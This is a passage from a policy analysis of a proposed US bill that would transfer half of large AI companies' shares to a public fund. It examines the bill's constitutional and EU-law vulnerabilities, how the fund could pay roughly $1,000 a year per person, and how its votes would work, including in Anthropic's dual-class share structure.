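The Federal Circuit threw out the ruling in 2017 because it found that Starr had no right to bring the claim. If a company issues shares too cheaply, the company itself is harmed, and its shareholders lose only through their stake in it. The claim therefore belonged to AIG, whose board had decided in 2013 not to pursue it. The appeals court did not decide whether the government had acted lawfully, and in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

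The case therefore sets no precedent on whether the government can acquire shares this way. Wheeler's objection would not apply to the Sanders bill anyway, because Congress would authorize the transfer. AIG's board also agreed to give the government a stake in exchange for a rescue, whereas the companies would receive nothing under the bill.

The appeal suggests that individual shareholders would struggle to sue over the Sanders tax. The company could sue, but the government might argue that the company had lost nothing, because it would own the same computers and patents after issuing the shares. If both arguments succeeded, nobody would have a claim. A court would probably not accept that result, since the company could normally have sold the shares for money.

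Calling the transfer a tax would also help the government by delaying legal challenges, even if a court later decided that it was a taking. The federal Anti-Injunction Act generally stops people from suing to block a tax before they pay it, so a company might have to hand over the shares first and then ask for them back. By then the fund could have elected half of the company's directors, and a divided board might be unable to agree to sue.

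The challengers seem to have the better argument on takings, mainly because of *Horne*. Their case would be weaker if the stake were small and carried no votes, and companies could pay cash instead.

### Whether the states would have to share the tax by population

Even if the transfer is a tax, it may be a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to apportion among the states so that each state's part of the revenue matches its part of the population. Suppose a country has two states with equal populations, and the AI companies in one are worth $900 and those in the other $100. To raise $500 from these companies, the government would have to collect $250 in each state, which is more than all the AI companies in the second state are worth. Apportionment would therefore make the Sanders tax impossible.

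The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, exempts income taxes from apportionment. But a company receives no income when it hands over newly issued shares, so the amendment would be unlikely to exempt a tax paid in them. Sanders calls his tax an excise, a tax on an activity or transaction, which does not have to be apportioned.

The most recent guidance comes from *Moore v. United States* (2024). Charles and Kathleen Moore had invested $40,000 in KisanKraft, an Indian company that sells tools to farmers, and owned about 13 percent of it. The company reinvested its profits and paid them no dividends. In 2017, Congress imposed a one-time tax on the past profits of such foreign companies, and the Moores received a bill for $14,729. They argued that they had received no income.

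The Supreme Court ruled against them by 7 to 2 because the company had earned income, which Congress could treat as belonging to its shareholders. But Tobin and Tobin (2026) note in *Living Constitutionalism, Originalism, and the Sixteenth Amendment* that the majority declined to decide whether Congress can tax gains that nobody has yet received. Four of the nine justices wrote that Congress could not do so without apportionment. The majority also did not rule on taxes on wealth.

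The Court did draw a general distinction between direct taxes, which are "imposed on persons or property", and indirect taxes, which fall on "activities and transactions" (quoted in the Independence Institute's *Clearing Up the Confusion About the Constitution’s Term “Direct Taxes”*, 2025). An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) uses a similar distinction to attack Sanders's separate wealth tax proposal. Critics could make the same case against the equity tax. A company with $201 million in AI receipts and one with $50 billion would both owe half their equity, so the amount depends on the company's value and hardly at all on how much AI business it does. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede in a footnote that their own tax is likely to look like a property tax "in economic effect".

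Older cases help Sanders more. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), before the Sixteenth Amendment, the Court upheld a 1 percent tax on corporate profits as an excise on doing business as a corporation. Between 1916 and 1926, Congress also taxed companies on the value of their stock, at 0.1 percent for much of that time, and the Court treated this tax as an excise on doing business. These cases suggest that a tax can be an excise even when its amount depends on property. Challengers would reply that a tax of 0.1 percent is a plausible charge for doing business, but a tax of 50 percent is mainly a way to acquire the company.

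A company would also owe matching shares whenever it issued more stock, and this requirement is easier to defend because a transaction triggers it. The 1 percent federal tax on share buybacks, in effect since 2023, also applies to a transaction.

Glogower (2024) thinks that the Court has given apportionment far too much importance and that its focus on labels protects the rich from taxation. If the justices agreed, the apportionment objection would mostly disappear. The votes in *Moore* make that unlikely for now, but under the precedents the government still has a better chance on apportionment than on takings.

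### Whether the president could dismiss the commissioners

The Sanders bill would give the fund's votes to the Commission, whose seven members the president could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal used the same words. On June 29, 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court struck down that protection.

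President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the trade commission, without claiming any of those grounds. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices ruled that he could do this. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove the officials who use it on his behalf. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect trade commissioners from dismissal.

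Whether the ruling covers Sanders's Commission depends on what counts as executive power. The Court wrote that an agency uses executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the clearest examples: making binding regulations, judging cases within the agency and suing in federal court. The Commission would do none of these, but would vote shares and choose directors, as a pension fund does. The Court accepted that some offices created by Congress may involve no executive power (DLA Piper, 2026).

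This defense has some merit but is probably too weak. The Commission would sit inside the Treasury and manage trillions of dollars of federal property. Congress would order it to promote worker welfare, public safety and other goals, and its directors could pursue them even against the financial interests of the other owners, which a pension fund cannot do. A court could easily conclude that the Commission was carrying out a congressional mandate against private companies.

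Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the Commission as modeled on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal by 5 to 4 in *Trump v. Cook*. As the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026), the majority relied on the bank's history, comparing it to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the country's founders had wanted to protect from political pressure. So the exception may cover no other agency. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the exception was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to Talking Points Memo.

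Supporters of the Commission could point out that the federal government owned a fifth of both early banks. But the Court was worried about politicians manipulating the money supply, and a fund that owns AI companies has no role in setting it.

The bill's method of choosing commissioners may also be unconstitutional. The president would have to pick each one from a list written by the Senate majority leader or the speaker of the House. The bill sets no minimum length for these lists, so a leader could submit a single name and in effect make the appointment. The Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress may not appoint officials who carry out federal law.

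If a court struck down only the protection from dismissal, the Commission would continue, but the president could replace its members and so influence half of the votes in every large American AI company, which the protection was supposed to prevent. Companies would argue that the whole Commission should fall, because Congress would never have given it these powers without independence. The bill has no clause about what should survive if a court strikes down part of it. Courts usually keep as much of a law as they can, but Cleary Gottlieb expects more challenges of this kind after *Slaughter*.

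Congress could still limit the president's influence in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority for any decision. The Sanders bill has neither rule. It allows at most four of the seven commissioners to belong to one party, so requiring five votes for every decision would prevent any party from acting alone. But if the president dismissed the other three, the Commission could not vote its shares. This would protect companies from a partisan fund, but the public would also lose its say.

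### Limits in European Union law

A European government copying the bill would face different limits. The EU treaties let each country decide how much of its economy the state owns. But they also protect investors' freedom to move capital between member states, and the EU's Court of Justice has used this freedom to strike down special rights that governments kept in companies, often through golden shares.

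Two rulings from June 2002 show when a state may keep special powers over a company. France required its approval before anyone could hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the oil company Elf Aquitaine, and it could block the sale of important subsidiaries. The court accepted that France could protect its oil supply but struck down these powers because investors could not tell when the minister would use them. Belgium could block certain sales by two gas companies. The court allowed this because the minister had a short deadline to object, could act only to protect energy supplies and had to give reasons that a judge could review.

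Reserving board seats for a government can break the rules too. A German law on Volkswagen gave the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony two seats each on the supervisory board, as long as they owned any shares. It also capped each shareholder's votes at 20 percent and required more than 80 percent for major decisions, so Lower Saxony could block them with its stake of about 20 percent. In 2007, the court ruled against the seats and against the combination of the two voting rules. Germany abolished the seats and the cap but kept the 80 percent requirement, which the court accepted in 2013.

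A public fund whose votes and board seats were proportional to its shares would avoid much of this problem, because it would have the same rights as any other shareholder. A European version of the Sanders bill would be more vulnerable to legal challenge if it copied the clause that lets the fund's directors put public goals ahead of the company's interests, since no private shareholder could appoint directors on those terms. The companies could also argue that taking half of their shares without payment violates the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires fair compensation when a government deprives people of their property.

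## How a public fund would hold the shares and pay people

If the Sanders bill survived in court, the fund would own half of every large American AI company. Sanders has promised that it could pay everyone in America about $1,000 a year. The fund would need a steady supply of cash for those payments, but it would hold shares, and many of the companies would be losing money or spending nearly everything they earned on computers.

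### The promised $1,000

The promised payment is based on Sanders's $7 trillion valuation of the shares. The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's market value each year, or $350 billion, which is $1,023 for each of the roughly 342 million people in the United States. The cost of running the fund would be deducted first but should be small. Norway's fund spends less than 0.05 percent of its assets a year on management, and the same rate here would take about $10 from each payment.

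The $7 trillion itself is harder to check. The current valuations of the country's top AI labs, which Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders’ New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year* gives as the source of the figure, can't fully explain it. Anthropic, at $965 billion (Newsday, 2026), and OpenAI, at $850 billion, are together worth about $1.8 trillion, and half of that is only $0.9 trillion. Half of Nvidia would add about $3 trillion, based on Baker's estimate that its value peaked at roughly 20 percent of US GDP, or about $6 trillion. The other $3 trillion would have to come mainly from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If Sanders's staff counted the full value of these companies, the estimate is too high, because the bill would tax only their AI businesses.

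The estimate also assumes that share prices would stay where they were before the tax. The forced breakups and the matching rule for new shares would both give investors reasons to pay less.

If share prices halved, which is a realistic possibility, the fund would be worth $3.5 trillion and each person would get about $510. Baker, who suspects a bubble, contrasts Nvidia's peak with Microsoft's in the technology bubble of the late 1990s, when Microsoft was worth less than 6 percent of GDP. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, also thinks the stock market looks "bubbly", based on share prices relative to earnings.

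The payments would fall quickly in a crash because the bill bases them on the fund's average value over a single year. With a five-year average, which Alaska uses for its fund, a sudden halving of share prices would cut the payment by about $100 a year for five years instead of by $510 at once. But the fund would have to pay out 9 percent of its remaining value in the first year, just when shares were cheap.

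The Treasury could value shares without a market price at the price of their most recent transaction, and would have to revalue them only once a year. After a crash, a private lab could keep its old valuation for months, and the fund would owe payments based on a price no buyer would offer.

Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money even if the bubble burst, but a family of four that relied on $4,000 a year would lose about half of it.

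### Where the cash would come from

According to Mollenkamp, Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. When reporters asked what would happen if they remained unprofitable, he answered, "We will see what happens" (quoted in Munis (2026), *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*).

A company pays the same dividend on every share of the same class, so it could not pay the fund without paying its private owners too. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion. That is about as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend on data centers and other long-lived assets in 2026, according to West's June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (West 2026). West also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that large technology companies will spend nearly $3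 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash.

Even profitable technology companies pay small dividends relative to their value. Microsoft paid out about 0.7 percent of its market value in 2025. If every company in the fund did the same, the fund would receive $49 billion, or about $140 a person.

The fund could press for larger dividends, but in American companies the board decides on dividends, so the fund's directors would need some support from the other half of the board. They would be unlikely to get it at a lab that still needs investors' money, because paying a dividend and then selling shares to replace the cash would shift value from the private owners to the fund. Suppose the lab is worth $1,000, and the fund and the private owners each own half. It pays a $100 dividend, $50 to each side. It then sells $100 of new shares to outside investors and gives the fund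 the free matching shares that the bill requires. The lab is worth $1,000 again and the fund still owns half, but the new investors have $100, which leaves $400 for the original private owners. Counting the dividend, the fund has gone from $500 to $550 and those owners have gone from $500 to $450.

If a company has to sell shares to replace the cash it pays out, half of every forced dividend is a transfer from the private owners to the fund. To pay a dividend of 5 percent of its June valuation, OpenAI would need $42 billion on top of the money to cover its losses.

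The fund could instead sell some of its shares, though it is unclear whether the bill allows this. Axios and Mollenkamp both read it as a ban on selling, but the text introduced in the U.S. Senate says only that no payment from the fund "shall require" a sale, which could leave the Commission free to sell. If Axios and Mollenkamp are right, the fund could pay only what it received in dividends or borrowed, and the 5 percent would be a ceiling that its payments might never approach.

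Suppose the Commission could sell shares and sold 5 percent of those it had left every year. The fund's stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to 50 × 0.95ᵗ percent after t years, or about 18 percent after 20 years. Payments to people would depend on the share price. In the table, the payment starts at $1,000, the population stays the same and the companies pay no dividends.

| Years of selling | Fund's stake | Payment if share prices stay flat | Payment if they rise 5% a year | Payment if they rise 10% a year |
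|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 5 | 39% | $774 | $988 | $1,246 |
| 10 | 30% | $599 | $975 | $1,553 |
| 20 | 18% | $358 | $951 | $2,412 |

Avi-Yonah warns that a government living off share sales would eventually run out of shares, which is right if it needs a fixed sum each year. If prices stayed flat, selling $350 billion of shares a year would use up the $7 trillion in 20 years. But a fund that sold 5 percent of its remaining shares each year would never run out, and if share prices rose by more than about 5.3 percent a year, its payments would grow even as its stake shrank. The fund would still lose influence, because its share of the votes would fall from half to less than a fifth after 20 years.

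In an essay written before Avi-Yonah's article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz argued that a fund with such a large stake could raise cash by regularly selling shares without weakening its influence over the companies. That holds for a few years, because a 40 percent owner can still dominate a company whose other shares are spread among many owners, but it does not hold for 20 years. Selling shares also departs from their 2025 law article, in which they wanted the fund to keep its shares and borrow against them so that the public would have a say.

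If the fund borrowed to make its payments instead of selling shares, it would keep its votes but owe interest. If it borrowed $350 billion a year at 4.5 percent and share prices stayed flat, its debt would exceed the value of its shares in the 15th year. Rising share prices would delay that point, but they would also raise the payments. If the shares gained 7 percent a year and the fund borrowed 5 percent of their current value each year, its debt would still exceed their value after about 27 years. The fund could keep borrowing indefinitely only if its shares gained at least 5 percentage points a year more than the interest rate.

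Private lenders would probably demand the right to sell the shares if prices fell, so the fund could lose its stake in a crash. Lenders to the federal government would not need that right, but the government can already borrow on its own credit, and sending people borrowed money would raise the national debt.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the shares. For example, the fund could sell investors the right to buy its shares at 20 percent above today's price. It would collect cash now, but if the shares doubled, the investors would get most of the gain, even though the fund's purpose is to give the public the gains from AI.

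Buybacks, which large technology companies use heavily, may be the most workable source of cash. If a fund owned half of a company and supplied half of the shares the company bought back, it would receive half of the money and still own half of the company. A strict ban on selling would rule this out, so Congress should exempt sales that leave the fund's percentage unchanged. Buybacks would not provide cash to a fund whose companies have none to spare, and no financial technique avoids that problem for a loss-making lab. The fund would have to wait for profits, sell its claim on them or borrow against them.

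### What Congress would still have to decide

Under the bill, 5 percent of the fund's value is "authorized to be appropriated", which means that Congress may spend the money later. Congress would have to pass another law to spend any of it, and could choose to spend less or nothing, so the bill alone would not send anyone a check.

The other law would also have to specify what the money is for. The bill lists direct payments along with health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. Paying everyone $1,000 would use up the whole $350 billion, leaving nothing at first for the other purposes. Sanders expects the social programs to come later, as AI companies grow. When an interviewer asked him how much $1,000 would help if AI permanently changed the economy, he said public representation on the companies' boards was "the more important point" (NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give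 Americans more control over AI* (2026)).

The limit for each fiscal year depends on the fund's value at the end of every month in that year, so nobody would know the exact limit until the year was over. Congress would have to work from an estimate or make the payments after the year ended.

The government's existing shareholdings offer no better model. Schena (2026) notes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that their income goes back to the government with no specific use defined in advance. He sees no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people AI had harmed.

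Congress could also divert the money after payments to people had begun. The Hoover Institution cites Social Security, the federal pension program. Under the 1935 law, payroll taxes were to build up a large reserve, but within four years Congress had largely abandoned that plan and was moving to a system in which current workers pay for current pensions. Canada has protected its pension fund better. The fund's assets, more than C$700 billion, are legally separate from general government finances, and changing the fund's governing law takes broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. The Sanders fund would sit inside the US Treasury, and an ordinary act of Congress could change its payout rule.

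### Norway's fund

Norway's arrangement is the opposite of the one Sanders proposes. The state puts its oil and gas revenue, including income from fields it partly owns, into a fund that invests only abroad. Investing abroad keeps the oil income from driving up Norwegian prices and the exchange rate, which would hurt other exporters.

The fund holds about 70 percent of its money in shares and most of the rest in bonds, with a little in property and renewable energy. It may not own more than 10 percent of the voting shares in any listed company, and on average it owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies. It votes its shares, but it doesn't try to run the companies.

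Under a rule dating from 2001, Norway's government should, over time, spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the fund keeps its purchasing power for later generations. Politicians first put that return at 4 percent and lowered it to 3 percent in 2017. They can spend more in a recession and are supposed to spend less in a boom. The rule is only a guideline that the main parties have accepted, but it is still in place. The money goes into the national budget, not to Norwegians as checks, and pays for about a quarter of government spending.

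The fund owns bonds and shares in thousands of established companies, so interest and dividends cover much of what the government withdraws. Under a 3 percent rule, a $7 trillion fund could pay about $610 a person instead of $1,020.

A 5 percent payout is defensible for a fund that owns mostly shares, since American shares have historically returned more than that after inflation, but it leaves less room for weak returns. If the fund earned 3 percent a year after inflation and paid out 5 percent, it would lose about 35 percent of its purchasing power in 20 years. Investors have already bid up AI shares because they expect rapid growth. Sanders could still argue that the shares will return much more than 3 percent, but for them to do unusually well, the companies would have to grow faster than investors expect.

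### Alaska's dividend

Alaska is the better precedent for yearly checks, and Sanders cites it in the bill. In 1976, voters amended the state's constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a permanent fund. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The fund now holds $91 billion, according to Schena.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid a dividend to nearly everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. The bill lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 figure includes $662 of energy relief. The 2026 dividend is $1,200.

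The amounts have varied so much partly because politicians no longer follow the formula in a 1980s law, which ties the dividend to the fund's average earnings over five years. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, the state ran short of money, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the amount set aside for dividends. Each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017 because the legislature has to appropriate the dividend each year like any other spending, and the governor can veto it.

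A 2018 law then capped what the state may withdraw, and the cap is now 5 percent of the fund's average value. The law did not set how much of that should go to residents and how much to schools, police and other services, and legislators have fought over the split nearly every year since. The old formula, which is still law, would have paid well over $3,000 per person in 2025. Payments of $1,200 to about 600,000 people cost roughly $720 million, which is less than 1 percent of the fund.

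A federal fund would invite the same fight, because the Sanders bill also sets a 5 percent limit and requires lawmakers to decide each year how to divide the money. If Congress divided it as Alaska does now, people would get less than $200 each from a $7 trillion fund. Alaska's check has at least survived, unlike Sweden's wage-earner funds, probably because residents notice when it shrinks.

Research on whether Alaska's dividend made people stop working is fairly encouraging. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began in 1982. Afterwards, about the same fraction of people had jobs in Alaska as in the comparison states, but the fraction working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher. Jones and Marinescu suggest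 that some people did work less, but that residents spent their dividends locally and so created jobs for others.

*Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (Berman and Reamey, 2016) estimated that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 of Alaska's roughly 740,000 people above the poverty line each year.

These findings apply reasonably well to a national payment of $1,000, which would be about the same size. They provide little evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to replace lost wages. They also come from a state that got its money from oil, so they don't cover any harm that taking shares from their owners might cause.

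### Concentration in one industry

Norway and Alaska both used money from oil, a risky local resource, to buy a broad range of investments. When the oil price falls, their funds still own shares in drugmakers, banks and shops. The Sanders fund would instead take shares in one industry of one country and keep them.

When the last technology bubble burst, the Nasdaq index, which is heavy with technology companies, fell by about 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and took 15 years to return to its peak. A similar fall would reduce the fund to $1.5 trillion and the yearly payment to about $225. Norway's fund also lost 23 percent in 2008 and 14 percent in 2022, but it recovered within a few years both times.

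AI could also succeed while the fund did badly. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* points out that the profits may go to the labs' suppliers or to the companies that use AI, or that competition may pass most of the benefit to consumers through low prices. The bill partly addresses the first possibility by taxing chipmakers and data centers, but it doesn't address the others. If free models became nearly as good as paid ones, insurers and retailers might save a lot on staff while the labs' shares collapsed. Windfall Trust recommends holding a wider range of stocks.

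Concentrating on AI shares does suit a fund meant to insure people against lost wages, because a fund spread across the world economy would gain less if AI companies prospered at workers' expense. But such insurance pays irregularly, so it is a poor way to fund a promised $1,000 every year. It would make more sense to save money while wages held up and spend it when they fell.

The fund could gradually sell AI shares and buy others, as an investor with too much money in one company would, but it would lose the votes that Sanders wants most. The law would also have to change, because the general rule for federal trust funds, which the bill appears to leave in place, lets the Treasury invest spare cash only in US government debt.

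Unlike Norway and Alaska, which saved the proceeds of oil they owned, the Sanders fund would take its wealth from private owners. Axios notes that these owners include workers with retirement accounts and members of public pension funds.

Most of them would still gain more than they lost. An equal part of a $7 trillion fund is worth about $20,500 a person, and the tax takes half of what someone already has in AI companies, so a person with $41,000 of AI shares would break even. If AI companies made up a third of a typical index fund, that person would have about $123,000 invested. Most Americans have less, and the richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that American households hold. This comparison slightly overstates the fund's benefit, because people can sell their own shares whenever they like but could not sell their part of the fund.

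Congress could solve that by giving people the shares themselves. Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered this and saw the visibility of the benefit as an advantage. Each person could then decide whether to sell, and the government would not have to find any cash. But they preferred a fund because millions of small shareholders rarely vote and could not steer a company. People short of money would also be the first to sell, possibly before the gains arrived. The Trump administration faces a similar choice about any shares it receives. Munis cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favors a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put the shares into Trump accounts for children.

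### Who counts as the public

The bill provides for direct payments to "the American people" and a decent standard of living for everyone "in the United States". An American retired in Portugal fits only the first description, while an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle fits the second but perhaps not the first. Congress would have to choose between them. Excluding the some 25 million residents who are not citizens would deny each of them a payment of $1,020 and raise everyone else's only to about $1,100.

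Before Alaska had paid any dividends, it planned to give each adult one unit of money for every year of residence since 1959, so a lifelong Alaskan would have received many times as much as a newcomer. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down the plan because it treated newer residents as lesser citizens. Alaska then decided to pay everyone the same amount.

Equal payments are simple, and nobody has to prove that they lost a job to AI, but each person receives little. Sanders fears that AI will destroy tens of millions of jobs over the next decade. If 10 million people lost their jobs, dividing $350 billion a year among them would give each $35,000. An equal payment would give them $1,000, the same as everyone else, including the engineers who built the system. Windfall Trust observes that the fund would not specifically help displaced workers or the creators whose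 work trained the models.

The fund would do even less for people abroad. In October 2025, OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. That is more than twice the population of the United States, so most users must live in other countries. Many of the workers at risk also live abroad. If an American bank replaced a call center in Manila with an AI system, the Filipino workers would lose their wages, while the fund would pay part of the AI company's gains to people in the United States.

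Sharing the money with the whole world would give each person about $43 a year. That is little in rich countries but a noticeable sum for someone living on $3 a day. No American politician in this debate has proposed it, and voters would probably reject it. Congress could, for example, set aside 5 percent of the $350 billion, or $17.5 billion, for foreign workers, which would reduce each American's payment by only about $50.

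Other governments could try to collect for their own citizens. The easiest way would be a tax on AI companies' local sales, like the digital services taxes that several European countries already have. Copying the Sanders bill would be harder. If a second country imposed the same tax on the same company, each government would be entitled to half the shares, and the private owners would have nothing left.

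## How the public's votes would be cast

Sanders wants the fund to use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions, including ones that could cause widespread job losses, as Mollenkamp reported. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives shareholders a vote on only a few matters, including the election of directors, mergers and changes to the company's charter. The board and the managers decide whether to release a model, build a data center or lay off staff. The fund would therefore have to act mainly through the directors it elected.

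### What half, a fifth or a twentieth of the votes can do

Under Delaware law, a merger needs the support of more than half of all the votes that exist, so an owner who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who votes no. In a board election, unless the company has chosen another rule, the candidates with the most votes win, and owners who don't vote aren't counted either way.

Suppose a company has 100 votes and the fund holds 50. The fund can stop any merger, because a merger needs more than half the votes. It can't approve a merger alone, but it needs only one more vote. In a board election, the fund could nominate a candidate for every seat. If all the private owners voted for the same rival candidates, the result would be a tie. If the owner of one private share didn't vote, the fund's candidates would win every seat by 50 votes to 49.

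The bill directs the Commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. At a company whose shares are spread among many owners, that could be the whole board. If Sanders wants the Commission to fill only half the seats, he could require cumulative voting, which lets owners give all their votes to a few candidates and so win seats roughly in proportion to their shares.

With a smaller stake, the public would need other owners to vote with it to win. The table assumes that each share has one vote and that the other owners vote 80 percent of their shares.

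| Fund's stake | Other owners' votes it needs to elect its directors | To approve a merger | To block a merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | A single share | None |
| 20% | 34% | 47% | 22% |
| 5% | 47% | 59% | 34% |

A fund with 20 percent of the votes would often win, since it would need to persuade only about a third of the other voters. With 5 percent, it could speak at meetings, propose resolutions and decide a close vote, but do little else.

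If the fund's directors held half the seats on a board, they could block motions but not pass them on their own. A motion fails on a tie, so they could refuse to approve a budget, a merger or a sale of new shares. But if the managers already had the authority to release a new model, ordering them to hold it back would take a majority of the board, and the fund's directors would be one vote short. A half-public board would therefore be better at blocking deals than at blocking the products that worry Sanders.

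### The Commission

The seven commissioners would be a chair, a vice-chair, and five specialists. One specialist would represent labor and another would represent public safety or national security. Of the other three, one would need experience in managing a large public or institutional fund, one in AI, and one in privacy.

The Senate majority leader would write the lists of candidates for four seats, including the chair, and the speaker of the House would write the lists for the other three. Minority party leaders would write none, although senior members of both parties on the relevant committees would be consulted about the specialists. If one party led both chambers, its leaders would control every list. The limit of four commissioners from one party would then be weaker than it appears, because those leaders could fill the other three seats with sympathetic independents.

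Commissioners would serve five-year terms. The text in the U.S. Senate does not stagger these terms, so all seven commissioners could leave at about the same time. Commissioners could not own AI shares, could not have worked for a taxed company in the previous two years, and could not join one for five years afterwards. These rules would make it harder for a company to reward a friendly commissioner with a job, but they would also exclude many of the people who know most about advanced AI.

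Pay could be a bigger obstacle to hiring. Commissioners would earn a daily rate equivalent to just under $200,000 a year. The executive director would earn at most about $185,000, which is a good government salary, but would be running a fund about three times the size of Norway's.

The Commission would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and solvency. The bill does not rank them. If a company wanted to build a data center powered by natural gas, for example, the data center would create construction jobs and bring in revenue, but it would also pollute. The Commission could defend a vote for or against it, so it would be hard to show that the Commission had done its job badly. The goals also do not include high returns, although the payments to the public would depend on them.

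The fund's representatives on each board would have to pursue the same five goals. Directors normally owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and in an ordinary Delaware corporation they may help other people only if doing so ultimately benefits the shareholders. The bill would let the fund's representatives advance the five goals even when this conflicted with the financial interests of the company or its other owners. Nobody could challenge the representatives or the board's decision for advancing those goals.

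This clause would matter more for jobs than for safety. If a board delays a model for six months of tests, the directors can usually argue that a disaster would have cost the company more, and courts rarely second-guess them. Directors would find it much harder to argue that shareholders benefit when the company refuses to sell a profitable product because it would replace call-center workers. A shareholder might win a lawsuit over that decision today, but would lose under the bill. The privately elected directors would still owe their ordinary duties, so the two halves of the board would have different goals.

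The Commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months. It would also have to report each year on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company. But another clause bars commissioners from those boards, so other people would represent them there. Read literally, the two clauses mean the yearly report would cover nobody. Sanders would need to fix this for the public to know what its directors were doing, since the most important decisions are made in boardrooms.

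The bill's ban on coordinating competitors could also defeat one of its purposes. The Commission may not use its votes in rival companies in a way that "has the effect of coordinating" how they compete. Suppose it wants OpenAI and Anthropic to spend an extra three months testing their next models. Pushing for the delay at both companies would arguably coordinate their releases, but pushing for it at only one would let the other get ahead. An exception for safety measures would solve this, though companies might then use safety as a cover for agreeing to compete less.

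### Anthropic's two special shares

The fund would often encounter companies with dual-class shares. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

Elon Musk's SpaceX also owns his AI company, xAI. According to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026), SpaceX insiders hold shares with ten votes each, and Musk has a claim to about 42 percent of the company's cash but more than 80 percent of the votes. If the bill applied to a company with this structure, the fund would get half of the votes, compared with about a sixth if its shares carried one vote each, and Musk's share of the votes would fall to a little over 40 percent.

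Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, set out five classes of shares, and Anthropic announced on November 20 that the sale to the public had closed (Anthropic, 2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds the only Class T share and uses it to elect four of the seven directors. The general vote decides the other three seats.

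Public investors bought Class A shares, which together carry 49.9 percent of the general vote no matter how many exist. According to the filing, their owners usually can't affect the outcome of a vote. A donated stake of 5 percent in Class A shares would therefore give the public no control, and the founders could outvote even a fund that owned every Class A share. Anthropic has already put some of its stock (6.5 percent, according to Vonk's 2026 *Anthropic goes public*) into its own charitable fund, and those shares have no votes.

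The Sanders bill would apparently require Anthropic to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share. The filing gives Class F an "aggregate" 50.1 percent, so the two Class F shares would presumably split that percentage.

| Class | Main holders now | What the class carries | What half of the class would give the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | A claim on profits; 49.9% of the general vote | Half of the claim; 24.95% of the general vote |
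| F | The founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | 25.05% of the general vote |
| T | The trust | Election of four directors | A tie with the trust |
| N | Amazon, Google and other partners | A claim on profits | Half of the claim |
| E | Employees | Votes on a few matters | Half of those votes |

The fund would have exactly half of the general vote. To stop it from filling the three general seats, the founders would need nearly every other private owner to vote with them. So the fund would probably win those seats, and could use them to replace two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.

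The fund's side would have an even larger share of the vote if the founders disagreed. Lichtenberg explains that when a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F share is voted in proportion to the Class A votes. If the founders' half of Class F still followed this rule, and the count included the fund's own Class A shares, at least half of the founders' 25.05 percent would be added to the fund's side, bringing it to more than 62 percent of the general vote.

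The fund would still not control the company, because the trust's four directors are a majority. With one Class T share each, the fund and the trust would tie in any election for those seats. Under Delaware law, directors normally stay in office until they are replaced, so the trust's directors would remain. The fund could stop the trust from replacing them but could not fill the seats itself.

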